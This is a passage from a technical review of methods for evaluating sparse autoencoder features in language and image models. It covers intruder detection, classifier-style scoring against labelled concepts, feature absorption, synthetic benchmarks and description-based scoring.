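| Fuzzing | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Detection | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The improvement came from fine-tuning, not from switching to a larger model, which did slightly worse than the old one before it was fine-tuned. But fine-tuning brought the scores closest to those from fuzzing, which depends on written descriptions. This may be because Paulo and Belrose trained only on features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Descriptions therefore influenced which patterns the embedding model learned to recognise, even though it never sees them. It could underrate features that people recognise but descriptions fail to capture, and those are the features that a test without descriptions should help to find.

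Paulo and Belrose report that embedding scores (correlation 0.78) agree with people as well as a language model's intruder scores do (0.75). They don't name the language model, but it is very unlikely to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose correlation was 0.83. Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.76, is a better fit. With 105 features, the 95% confidence interval around 0.78 runs from about 0.69 to 0.85, so none of these differences means much.

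The paper's conclusion still says that the embedding scores agree less well with people than the language model's scores do. That was true in the preprint, where the correlations were 0.48 and 0.84 respectively, and the sentence seems to be left over from that version.

For SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, embedding scores had a correlation of 0.84 with a language model's intruder scores over 50 features. For similar dictionaries on Pythia-160M, the correlation was 0.67 over 230 features. Neither comparison involved human participants.

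### Choosing between sentences and between features

Anthropic researchers had already built two tests in which a model judges features from examples. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, started from the common problem that a feature doesn't respond to everything its examples suggest it should. A "flower" feature, for instance, might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not on another.

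One contrastive evaluation uses a list of concepts such as photosynthesis, sarcasm and getting bored in class. For each concept, Claude writes a sentence that involves it and a second sentence that is as similar as possible but doesn't. The researchers then find the features that are active on only one of the two sentences. For each of these features, Claude sees the feature's activating examples and both sentences, and chooses the sentence that activated the feature, which it would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

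Suppose the pair is "The kitchen smelled of rotting fruit" and "The kitchen smelled of fresh fruit". If a feature for decay is active only on the first, its examples make the choice easy. But if the feature active only on the first is one for fruit, its examples fit both sentences and Claude has to guess. The score then falls because the feature missed the second sentence, a failure that intruder detection would almost never reveal. If the fruit feature misses both sentences, it isn't tested on this pair. The contrastive evaluation therefore detects some missed texts but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

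In the sort evaluation, Claude sees the strongest examples of two features and another passage, and has to choose which feature the passage activates. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature's strongest examples can predict its other activations, and whether people could tell apart the many closely related features in an SAE. Random pairs are a poor test of the second question, because if a feature in a dictionary of 260,000 has 50 close relatives, only about one in 5,000 of its pairings would be with one of them.

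In the same update, Anthropic researchers used the tests to compare six types of SAE. They kept three metrics, including versions of both tests, because these improved as the training loss fell in larger or longer-trained SAEs. The newer types scored better than the standard one, but the researchers couldn't tell the newer types apart by their scores. Because they chose the metrics this way, the scores are not fully independent evidence that a lower loss makes features more interpretable.

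### Later use at Anthropic

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also used both tests in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of parts of the language model across several layers. On both tests, features from these transcoders did better than features from single-layer transcoders, and both kinds of feature did much better than the model's own neurons.

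Scores on both tests also improved as the transcoders grew, whereas Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in wider SAEs. Both results can hold because a narrower feature has more uniform examples, which makes its pattern easier to recognise even if the feature fails to activate on more of the texts that resemble them. The comparison is rough, since Ameisen and colleagues also trained the larger transcoders for longer, but it is a good reason not to use recognisability as a stand-in for sensitivity when choosing a dictionary size.

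A reader commenting on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about this research, puts the error rate on the sort evaluation at around 10% and calls that slightly concerning. Suppose a judge could assign every feature to one of $k$ equally large categories but couldn't distinguish features within a category. Two random features share a category with probability $1/k$, and the judge then has to guess, so the error rate is $1/(2k)$. With 25 categories it is 2%, as the reader notes, but with five it is 10%. A score of 90% is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a judge could get it on random pairs just by knowing which of five broad subjects each feature belongs to. Claude's real errors probably have other causes too.

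The two tests never became standard in Anthropic's published work. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues did not systematically analyze interpretability in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues judged interpretability by reading activating examples.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, used a different forced choice. They trained one SAE on single tokens and another on the average activation vector of a whole turn in a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to identify a turn among ten from the features active on it. It succeeded 95% of the time with the token-level features and 74% with the turn-level ones, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet as a complete description of a turn, it preferred the turn-level features 77% of the time. Der and colleagues explain that token-level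 features often contain specific words or phrases from the turn, which make the turn easy to identify without capturing much of what it is about. Intruder detection has the same bias, since a feature for one exact phrase is among the easiest to recognise.

### Whether an interpretable feature needs a description

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, whether or not anyone can explain how. Their preprint also required the person to understand the feature's meaning intuitively, but the 2026 version drops that requirement. They say that earlier work, including one of their own papers, instead assumed that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words.

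The argument for this definition is partly practical. Before a description is written, a researcher must decide how many examples to show the writer, which ones to show, and how long the description should be. Each choice can change the score, even though it has nothing to do with the feature. People also recognise many things that they can't describe well, such as a friend's handwriting or a composer's style. It would be odd to call a feature for a writing style uninterpretable because nobody could describe it well, if readers could pick out its texts every time.

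When Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves, they found most intruders without writing anything down, so the task doesn't require written descriptions. But they may well have thought "these are all about instruments" before answering, so their results don't show that people can do it without using words at all.

The best argument for requiring words is that a judge can pick out the intruder with only a rough idea of the pattern. If four passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge and the intruder is about tax law, the judge will get the right answer whether the feature responds to that bridge, to all bridges or to San Francisco. Many of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested would probably pass against random intruders too, because worked solutions look nothing like ordinary web text. The judge wouldn't have to know whether the feature responds to reasoning or to the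 word "wait". Someone writing a description has to choose between these possibilities, and a counterexample can then prove the description wrong.

Words are also necessary for many uses of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues describe the aim of their field as explaining a network's computations in language that people understand. They draw diagrams of how features influence one another, and nobody could follow such a diagram if every node were a pile of passages. (They also write that interpretability is "ultimately a qualitative property", best judged by looking at features in action, which is closer to the view of Paulo and Belrose.)

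The argument from rough recognition is an objection to easy intruders. If the intruder were about another bridge, the judge would need a much more exact idea of the feature, whether or not they could put it into words. Descriptions have the same weakness when researchers test them only against random passages. The argument from use is harder to answer, because an operator who relies on a feature to flag harmful requests has to tell other people what it detects, and four examples aren't enough for that.

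A language model can nearly always find a label for a feature, so a label means little unless it predicts the feature's activity. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the coherence of features' examples from 1 to 5 and proposed a label of up to three words, or "no clear concept". They found a label for all 25 features of a standard SAE, and for 96% and 84% of the features in two more compact designs.

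The ratings have a similar problem, because there is no right answer to check them against, whereas an intruder either activates the feature or doesn't. The two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.74, but both could still be wrong. Ratings can, however, show what kind of pattern a feature has. In *fmxcoders* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scores a feature's strongest tokens separately for shared meaning and shared surface form. These ratings should distinguish a feature for the word "bridge" from a feature for bridges, even if both get the same intruder score.

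Paulo and Belrose's definition seems better for comparing SAEs, because it doesn't penalise an SAE for badly written descriptions. The choice of definition may not change many results, since fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder scores. It matters most for features that people recognise easily but descriptions predict badly. Researchers could look for these features by giving two judges the same passages to classify, and showing one judge activating examples and the other only a description. If the judge with examples did much better on a feature, and improving the description didn't close the gap, the feature would be a good candidate for a pattern that people can recognise but not put into words.

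## Evaluation on labelled examples

A judge can recognise a feature's pattern without knowing how many relevant examples the feature misses. To count the misses, a researcher needs texts or images already labelled with concepts, such as "mentions a bridge" or "contains a horse". The researcher treats the feature as a classifier for the concept and compares its activity with the labels.

### The feature as a classifier

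In the first section's worked table, a feature was active on 40 of the 100 passages that contained a concept and on 10 of the other 9,900. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.40. Researchers usually combine the two in the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, $TP$ is the number of relevant passages on which the feature is active, $FP$ the number of irrelevant ones on which it is active, and $FN$ the number of relevant ones it misses. Here the score is 80/150, or 0.53. The other feature in that section was active on all 100 relevant passages and 25 irrelevant ones. Its precision was also 0.80, but its F1 score is 200/225, or 0.89. Intruder detection could hardly tell these two features apart. A feature that was active on all 10,000 passages would have perfect recall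 and an F1 score of only 0.02.

Labelled datasets usually cover many concepts, and researchers often pair each feature with the concept it scores highest on, which inflates the score. If a feature were unrelated to all 300 concepts in a dataset, and chance moved each of its scores by about 0.05 in either direction, its highest score would be about 0.14 too high. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) avoids this by choosing the concept on one set of examples and scoring the feature on another.

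### Why precision or recall alone fails

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 measures of how well a concept fits a neuron, an SAE feature or another unit of a network. In their opening example, a unit is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the right concept is "pet". The table shows how four concepts score.

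| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Recall alone gives no reason to prefer "pet" to "dog" or "cat", because the unit is active on every dog and every cat. Precision alone gives no reason to prefer it to "animal". (Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, so what they call recall is precision in the sense used above, and the reverse.)

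They turn this example into two tests for any measure. The missing-labels test starts with the correct concept and deletes half its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure's score should fall in both tests. The table gives the share of units for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over several image and language models.

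| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Adding extra annotations never lowers precision. Removing a random half of the annotations lowers recall only about half the time, because the unit activates on about the same fraction of the remaining annotated inputs as of the full set, with small differences in either direction due to chance.

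AUC fails because concepts are often rare. In this version, AUC is the probability that a random activating input has a higher concept score than a random non-activating one. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 1% of inputs that contain its concept. Doubling the number of inputs annotated as containing the concept wrongly marks about 1% of the other inputs, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. If the concept appears in one input in 10,000, AUC falls only to 0.99995, while F1 still falls to 0.67. Many SAE features are at least that rare.

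Oikarinen and colleagues recommend F1, correlation and three other measures that passed both tests, though passing is only a minimum requirement for a good measure. On units with a known function, correlation was best at identifying the right concept, probably because it also uses activation strength. However, most of those units were in a network's final layer, and features in middle layers may behave differently.

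The missing-labels test also reveals a weakness of generated texts. When researchers generate inputs for a concept, they count those inputs as relevant and the rest of the collection as irrelevant, even though some of the rest contains the concept too. The measures that are reliable despite these incomplete labels fail the missing-labels test. Recall is one such measure, and the score of Tian and colleagues is a form of recall. If all ten texts for the nuclear weapons feature were about nuclear weapons, the feature could score 1 although it is also active on texts about other conflicts, just as "dog" gets perfect recall for the pet unit. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated inputs and precision on existing data, and combining the two in an F1 score.

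### Having Claude rate real text

In July 2024, Turner and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to annotate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each. Claude reasoned about how often each snippet mentioned the concept and how central the concept was, then rated the snippet from 0 to 10. A feature counted as active if it was active on any token in the snippet. The language model processed each snippet within a 2,048-token passage, so the features had far more context than the ten tokens in the test by Tian and colleagues.

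Turner and colleagues argue that recognising a concept is easier than generating it. A model that writes examples has to reproduce all the ways the concept comes up, in the right proportions. The snippets that the features missed support this. Besides the passage on axon growth, they included a forum discussion of ring roads and tunnel boring, rated 9 for transit infrastructure, and a film script about Angkor Wat, rated 9 for tourist destinations. A model asked to write about transit infrastructure would probably not have produced that forum discussion.

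But a rater can only recognise concepts that appear in the snippets, which is why the Golden Gate Bridge feature went untested. If one snippet in 50,000 mentioned the bridge, only about three in a set of 160,000 would mention it. Generated texts have a clear advantage for concepts this rare.

The rater's mistakes also matter more when a concept is rare. Suppose 160 of the 160,000 snippets contain a concept and Claude finds them all, but also gives a high rating to one in a thousand of the others. That adds about 160 irrelevant snippets, so a perfect feature would seem to miss about half of the relevant text. Turner and colleagues found that different versions of Claude mostly agreed, and their own spot checks were reassuring. The spot checks are better evidence, because versions of the same model may share mistakes.

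They also looked for the features that were active on the most snippets rated 9 or 10. By this measure, the features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10% of the dictionary, and even 0.1% of a million features is a thousand. A feature that responds to the history of tourist attractions was active on every snippet rated highly for tourist destinations. The most responsive feature for neuroscience seemed to be about experimental methods in studies of people, and they could not interpret the one for transit. Searching by recall alone tends to find broad features like these.

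Other features covered some of the gaps. One was active very close to the word "brain", often where the original brain sciences feature was off. Turner and colleagues conclude that one feature's sensitivity doesn't show how well an SAE as a whole captures a concept. But they couldn't account for all the clear instances of a concept even by combining interpretable features.

Models have since produced much more extensive annotations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Atlas, a system that tags passages in sampled documents, merges the tags into a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and trains an annotator to apply them to any text. The researchers used it to annotate 1.5 trillion tokens for training language models with built-in concepts. Such a collection could also supply many examples of concepts as rare as the Golden Gate Bridge, if the annotator makes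 very few mistakes.

### Why a general feature switches off on specific words

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested features on the first letters of words, because people can't disagree about these as they can about whether a text is relevant to neuroscience. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation vector at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on activation vectors. They then chose the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

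None of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched the probes' F1 scores. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter features with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the opposite. F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. Both ranges are well below the 200 to 250 that *Sparse but Wrong* estimates as correct for layer 12, so the best L0 for one set of concepts may not be best for an SAE overall. Chanin and colleagues warn against inferring an optimal L0 from their results, which varied by letter.

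One feature in layer 3 had an F1 score of 0.81 for words beginning with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short". A second feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. When Chanin and colleagues set this second feature to zero, the model's preference for the answer "S" fell far more than when they zeroed any other feature. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the second feature's direction that matched the S probe. So the "short" feature also supplied the information that the word begins with S. They call this "feature absorption".

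A small calculation shows why training favours it. Let $s$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. Suppose the activation vector on "short" is $s+t$, and other S words contain $s$ but not $t$. An SAE can reconstruct $s+t$ perfectly in two ways:

- It can use one feature for $s$ and one for $t$, each with a value of 1. The total activity is 2.
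- It can use a single feature with the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ and a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The total activity is about 1.41, and the S feature is off.

Training penalises total activity, so the second solution lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda$ every time "short" appears. The S feature can easily learn this exception. With encoder weights $s-t$, its value is $(s-t)\cdot(s+t) = 0$ on "short" and still 1 on other S words. Its decoder direction is still exactly $s$, so it looks like a perfect S feature to anyone who inspects its direction or its activating examples.

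The solution works because "short" always begins with S. If $t$ sometimes occurred without $s$, the merged feature would worsen the reconstruction of those texts by adding an unwanted S component. A feature for mathematics could likewise switch off on algebra, because a text about algebra is always about mathematics.

Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy, and they also produced it in a toy experiment with four known features. One was present 25% of the time and another 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the rarer one occurred only with the common one, the SAE's feature for the common one switched off whenever the rarer one was present. That feature's precision would still be perfect, but its recall would be 20/25, or 0.80.

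Some divisions of a concept are not a problem. One SAE had separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L", which a researcher can easily find and combine. The exceptions caused by absorption are harder to find because they are spread across features for individual words.

To measure how often it happens, Chanin and colleagues count a word as absorbed if three conditions hold:

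- The probe identifies its first letter correctly.
- All the SAE's main features for that letter are off.
- One other feature, which shares some of the probe's direction, has a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than any other.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, which may help explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on two other language models. The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words for which several features together carry the information about the letter and words on which the main feature is only weakly active. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, where the model has already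 moved the information about the letter to a later token.

Texts written to resemble a feature's examples would rarely reveal absorption. If the absorbed words made up 5% of the S words that a generating model uses, ten new texts would have only about a 40% chance of including one with such a word as its target, and a single failure would look like chance. Annotations on thousands of words show exactly which ones the feature misses. Checking the similarity between directions, as Tian and colleagues did, does not help much either, because the "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe. The feature's activation on "short" made up for this low similarity, since it was about five times as strong as the S feature's normal activation on its own words.

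*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that disrupting which words occur together during training reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160M. This fits the explanation that absorption depends on the specific concept always appearing with the general one.

### Artificial data with known features

In the first-letter test, the annotations are certain but the model's own features are unknown. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by constructing activation vectors as sums of known directions. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. Most of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature can be present only if its more general parent is. Features with the same parent can't be present together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

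They trained SAEs with only 4,096 features because they assumed that real SAEs also have fewer features than the language model does. Each SAE feature was scored as a classifier for the true feature with the closest direction. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true features reached 0.974. Raising L0 again increased recall and lowered precision. The data has no annotation errors and no concepts that lack a direction of their own, so neither can explain the SAEs' lower scores.

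The comparison between probes and SAEs slightly favours the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each probe the cut-off that maximised its F1 score, but counted an SAE feature as active whenever its value was above zero. Weak activations are often less precise, as Bricken and colleagues found for their Arabic feature, so a higher cut-off might have narrowed the gap. The probes also covered the 4,096 most frequent features, which may not be the ones the SAEs found.

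On this benchmark, a researcher who chose the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error would have picked one whose features were poor classifiers. The SAEs that reconstructed the data best were those that choose their active features one at a time, a method called matching pursuit. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data even better, but their F1 scores fell.

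Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, how strongly they are correlated, or whether they all correspond to single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present the benchmark as a minimum test. An SAE that fails on data meeting all its assumptions is unlikely to do well on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

### Human annotations of birds and objects

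Large image collections that people have annotated in detail are a good source of realistic data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

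For each concept, they first found the single feature with the highest F1 score. They then allowed up to three features to share a concept, counting the combination as active if any of its features is. Their procedure picks the feature that best fits the annotated images, weighting precision more than recall. It then sets aside the images on which that feature is active, picks the feature that best fits the rest, and stops when the combined F1 score no longer improves.

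Suppose 100 images show a horse. One feature is active on 60 of them and on 10 other images, for an F1 score of 120/170, or 0.71. A second feature is active on 30 of the remaining 40 horse images and on 10 different images without a horse. Together the two features are active on 90 horse images and 20 others, which raises the F1 score to 180/210, or 0.86.

Combinations of features did consistently better than single features on both collections, though worse than linear probes trained on the image models' outputs. In one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five features, although the procedure allowed 20. A low score for a single feature therefore often doesn't mean that the SAE has lost the concept. The single-feature score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to use one feature as a detector.

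How the features are combined also matters. Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE might represent a striped belly with one feature for stripes and one for bellies. Their procedure wouldn't help much in that case, because it would count every belly and every stripe. Picking out striped bellies would require both features to be active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) combines features this way. For images of a fish called the tench, requiring five features raised the F1 score from 0.446 to 0.768. For one-star reviews on Yelp, requiring three raised it from 0.541 to 0.590. Accepting any of several features helps when each covers part of a concept, as in absorption, while requiring all of them helps when each is too broad. The need for several features may also come from the SAE. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score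 from several features, but once TopK SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single TopK feature.

A larger dictionary has more candidate features for each concept, so some will match by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs scored higher when they were larger, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from that of a trained SAE of the same size. They also checked whether matched features responded to the concept itself, using pairs of images that differ in one attribute or object. If an edit turns a bird's plain breast into a spotted one, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

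With TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's outputs for birds, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to a size of 2,048, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A feature can therefore get a good F1 score by responding to something that merely accompanies the concept, such as a background. Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. Klotz and colleagues call this low, but the rate for birds is not negligible. Faulty edits may explain some of these changes, since about a tenth of the bird pairs that passed an automatic check failed a blind check by people.

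### When the annotations are wrong

Some features appeared to make errors only because the annotations were wrong or drew fine distinctions. Klotz and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated the features matched to "striped breast". All appeared to show striped breasts, although at least one lacked the annotation. For "orange upperparts", three of the four strongest images showed orange birds without the annotation, because the orange was on the underside. Those features seem to respond to orange plumage in general, which is a clear concept but not the annotated one.

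*InterPLM* (2024) reported a similar problem in proteins. It compared features from a protein language model with Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, and found that apparent false positives often pointed to missing annotations. Suppose a feature is active on 100 proteins, of which 60 have the matching annotation and another 20 should have it. The feature's measured precision is 0.60, but its real precision is 0.80.

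But not every false positive should be excused in this way. For "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated the feature in one SAE were all about tennis, but at least one contained no ball. The feature probably responded to the setting instead of the object. Someone has to look at the disputed images, ideally without knowing which ones activated the feature.

### Concepts that nobody listed

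The main problem with labelled examples is that they test only concepts that someone thought to list, and better annotations wouldn't solve it. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't match a feature to a concept missing from the annotations. *FaCT* (2025) gives examples from an image model. Some of the model's concepts were consistently active on grass or helmets, which the images' annotations didn't include, and others on the windows of a minivan, where the annotations were too coarse.

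A low score against every listed concept could therefore mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that its pattern isn't on the list. For example, a list might include "email" and "apology" but not apologies in business emails. If a tenth of the emails in a collection are business emails containing an apology, and a tenth of the apologies are in business emails, a feature active on exactly those apologies would have perfect precision for either concept but a recall of about 0.10, so its F1 score would be about 0.18.

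A longer list of concepts helps, and Atlas goes further than most by taking its concepts from the documents themselves. But 33,000 concepts are few compared with the millions of features in the largest SAEs, and the features that matter most to a researcher may be the ones nobody expected. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, points out that SAEs have mostly done badly in tests on known concepts. In one test, four simpler methods detected 500 listed concepts better than SAEs did. According to the paper, the positive results come from work that looks for concepts nobody had specified. Annotations can't measure success at finding such concepts, because they cover only concepts that were already listed.

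Intruder detection can help distinguish between the two explanations for a low score. If a judge easily recognises the feature's examples but no listed concept fits them, the list is probably incomplete. A researcher can add the missing concept and annotate fresh texts for it, but only after putting the pattern into words.

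## Evaluation through written descriptions

The most common way of testing a feature also starts by putting its pattern into words. One language model writes a description from the activating examples, and a second uses it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. For example, Paulo and colleagues show Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the active tokens, lists how strongly each one activates the feature, and asks for a short description.

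### Predicting the activation of every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation, which they used to score descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lays out the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five 64-token excerpts that strongly activate a neuron. Each token comes with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, with negative values set to 0.
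2. GPT-4 writes a description of what activates the neuron.
3. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some new excerpts, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The new excerpts are either five random ones or a mix of five strongly activating and five random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied almost the same method to SAE features, with GPT-3.5 making the predictions.

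Paulo and colleagues give an example of a good simulation for a feature described as responding to logical operators and conjunctions. In a passage about the price of a unit "plus installation and construction costs", the feature is active only on "plus", and the model predicted activation only there. When the actual and predicted values are both zero everywhere except on the same token, the correlation is 1. If the model had predicted as high a value for "and", which is also a conjunction, as for "plus", the correlation over the passage's 13 tokens (counting punctuation) would have been about 0.68. A real score pools the tokens of all the excerpts.

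Simulation is hard because the model has to predict which tokens activate a feature, not just which kind of text does. For example, another feature in the same study is active on web addresses that contain query parameters. Its simulation score was only 0.19 because the model had to guess which part of the address would activate it.

OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that the vast majority of the original neuron descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

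### Asking yes-or-no questions

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly every token, so knowing whether it is active usually matters more than knowing how strongly. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions, which take much less computation. They score each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 100 non-activating ones. The judge sees five passages at a time, in random order.

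In detection, the passages are unmarked and the judge answers 1 for each one that it expects to activate the feature. The prompt demonstrates this with the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. However, it is 0 for a passage about a defensive end and 1 for a passage about a tackle and a guard. All three players have football positions and none is a tight end, so the description gives no reason to treat these two passages differently.

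In fuzzing, the passages have marks around certain tokens, and the judge answers 1 only if every marked token fits the description. In the same demonstration, the passage about the defensive end has marks around "defensive" and "to the". The answer is 0 because "to the" has nothing to do with football. EleutherAI, the research group behind both tests, wrote in July 2024 that it made such wrongly marked passages by taking activating examples and marking randomly chosen tokens on which the feature was off.

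A description can do well on one test and badly on the other. The description of the feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a judge who sees marks on a web address doesn't have to guess where they should go. Another feature responds mainly to certain uses of "is", and its description began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". That description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge correctly accepted a marked "is", but linking verbs appear in so many passages that the description didn't help the judge choose between passages.

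Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores correlated at 0.75 with fuzzing and 0.44 with detection. All three tests agreed moderately with people's ratings of 81 descriptions (0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). They are therefore reasonable measures of whether a description fits a feature's activating examples, but they reveal little about sensitivity. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores depend heavily on pipeline choices, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a rule can do well on some test sets without using the description at all.

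### Writing test texts from a description

EleutherAI's generation scoring is the method most similar to that of Tian and colleagues. A language model is given a feature's description and writes ten texts that should activate the feature. The score is the number that do. The only major difference is that Tian and colleagues give the model examples instead of a description. EleutherAI tried generation scoring on 300 descriptions of features from a GPT-2 SAE and found that a significant fraction did not lead to activating texts. It suggested that the generating model might be too weak, or that the descriptions left out context that the features needed.

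Generated texts and detection catch opposite faults. Take EleutherAI's example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that 60% of its activating passages contain "don't stop" and 40% "won't stop", and that when a model writes freely about "stop", 5% of its texts contain either phrase. With a perfect judge and equal numbers of activating and random passages, three descriptions would score as follows:

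| Description | Generated texts that activate the feature | Detection accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| The word "stop" | 5% | nearly 100% |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 100% | 80% |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

The first description is too broad, but this barely lowers its detection score because few random passages contain "stop". The second is too narrow, but generated texts can't show this because none of them contains "won't stop". In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) group the common scores in the same way and use both kinds in their evaluation.

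Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, add a control to the generated texts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes texts from the description in 15 requests, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts, $A_c$, with its activations on ordinary sentences from a corpus, $A_n$. They call the result clarity:

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]}{|A_c|\,|A_n|} - 1\,\right|.$$

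The fraction is the share of pairs in which the generated text activates the feature more strongly than the ordinary sentence. Clarity is 0.8 if this happens in 90% of pairs and 0 if it happens in half of them. The absolute value allows for neurons that represent a concept with negative activations.

For SAE features, most pairs are ties because the feature is at zero on both texts. Taken literally, the formula would give a perfect 1 to a feature that was off on every text, so the software presumably counts a tie as half a win. Suppose it does, and the feature is active on a share $s$ of the generated texts and a share $f$ of the ordinary sentences, with similar strengths. The fraction is then $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(s-f)$, and clarity is $|s-f|$. This is the same correction as subtracting a control rate from the score of Tian and colleagues, which gives $\hat{S}_i - \hat{F}_i$. Clarity can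 therefore be read as a sensitivity score for texts that fit the description, with a deduction for activity on unrelated text.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use a simpler comparison, the input score. A model reads the description and writes five activating sentences, which should activate the feature, and five neutral ones, which should have nothing to do with the description. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the activating set. (For each sentence, they take the activation at its strongest token.)

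This test is easy to pass. If the feature is off on all the neutral sentences, a single weak activation in the other set is enough to pass. A feature that was active on only a fifth of the texts fitting its description would still pass with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The neutral sentences are also too different from the activating ones to test the limits of what the feature responds to. For example, a feature that responds to all bridges would easily pass with the description "the Golden Gate Bridge".

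He and colleagues also report a stricter measure, generative accuracy. A model writes ten sentences from the description, and a sentence counts as a success only if the feature's activation exceeds half the highest value recorded for it on Neuronpedia. Tian and colleagues accept any activation, so many of their successes would fail this test.

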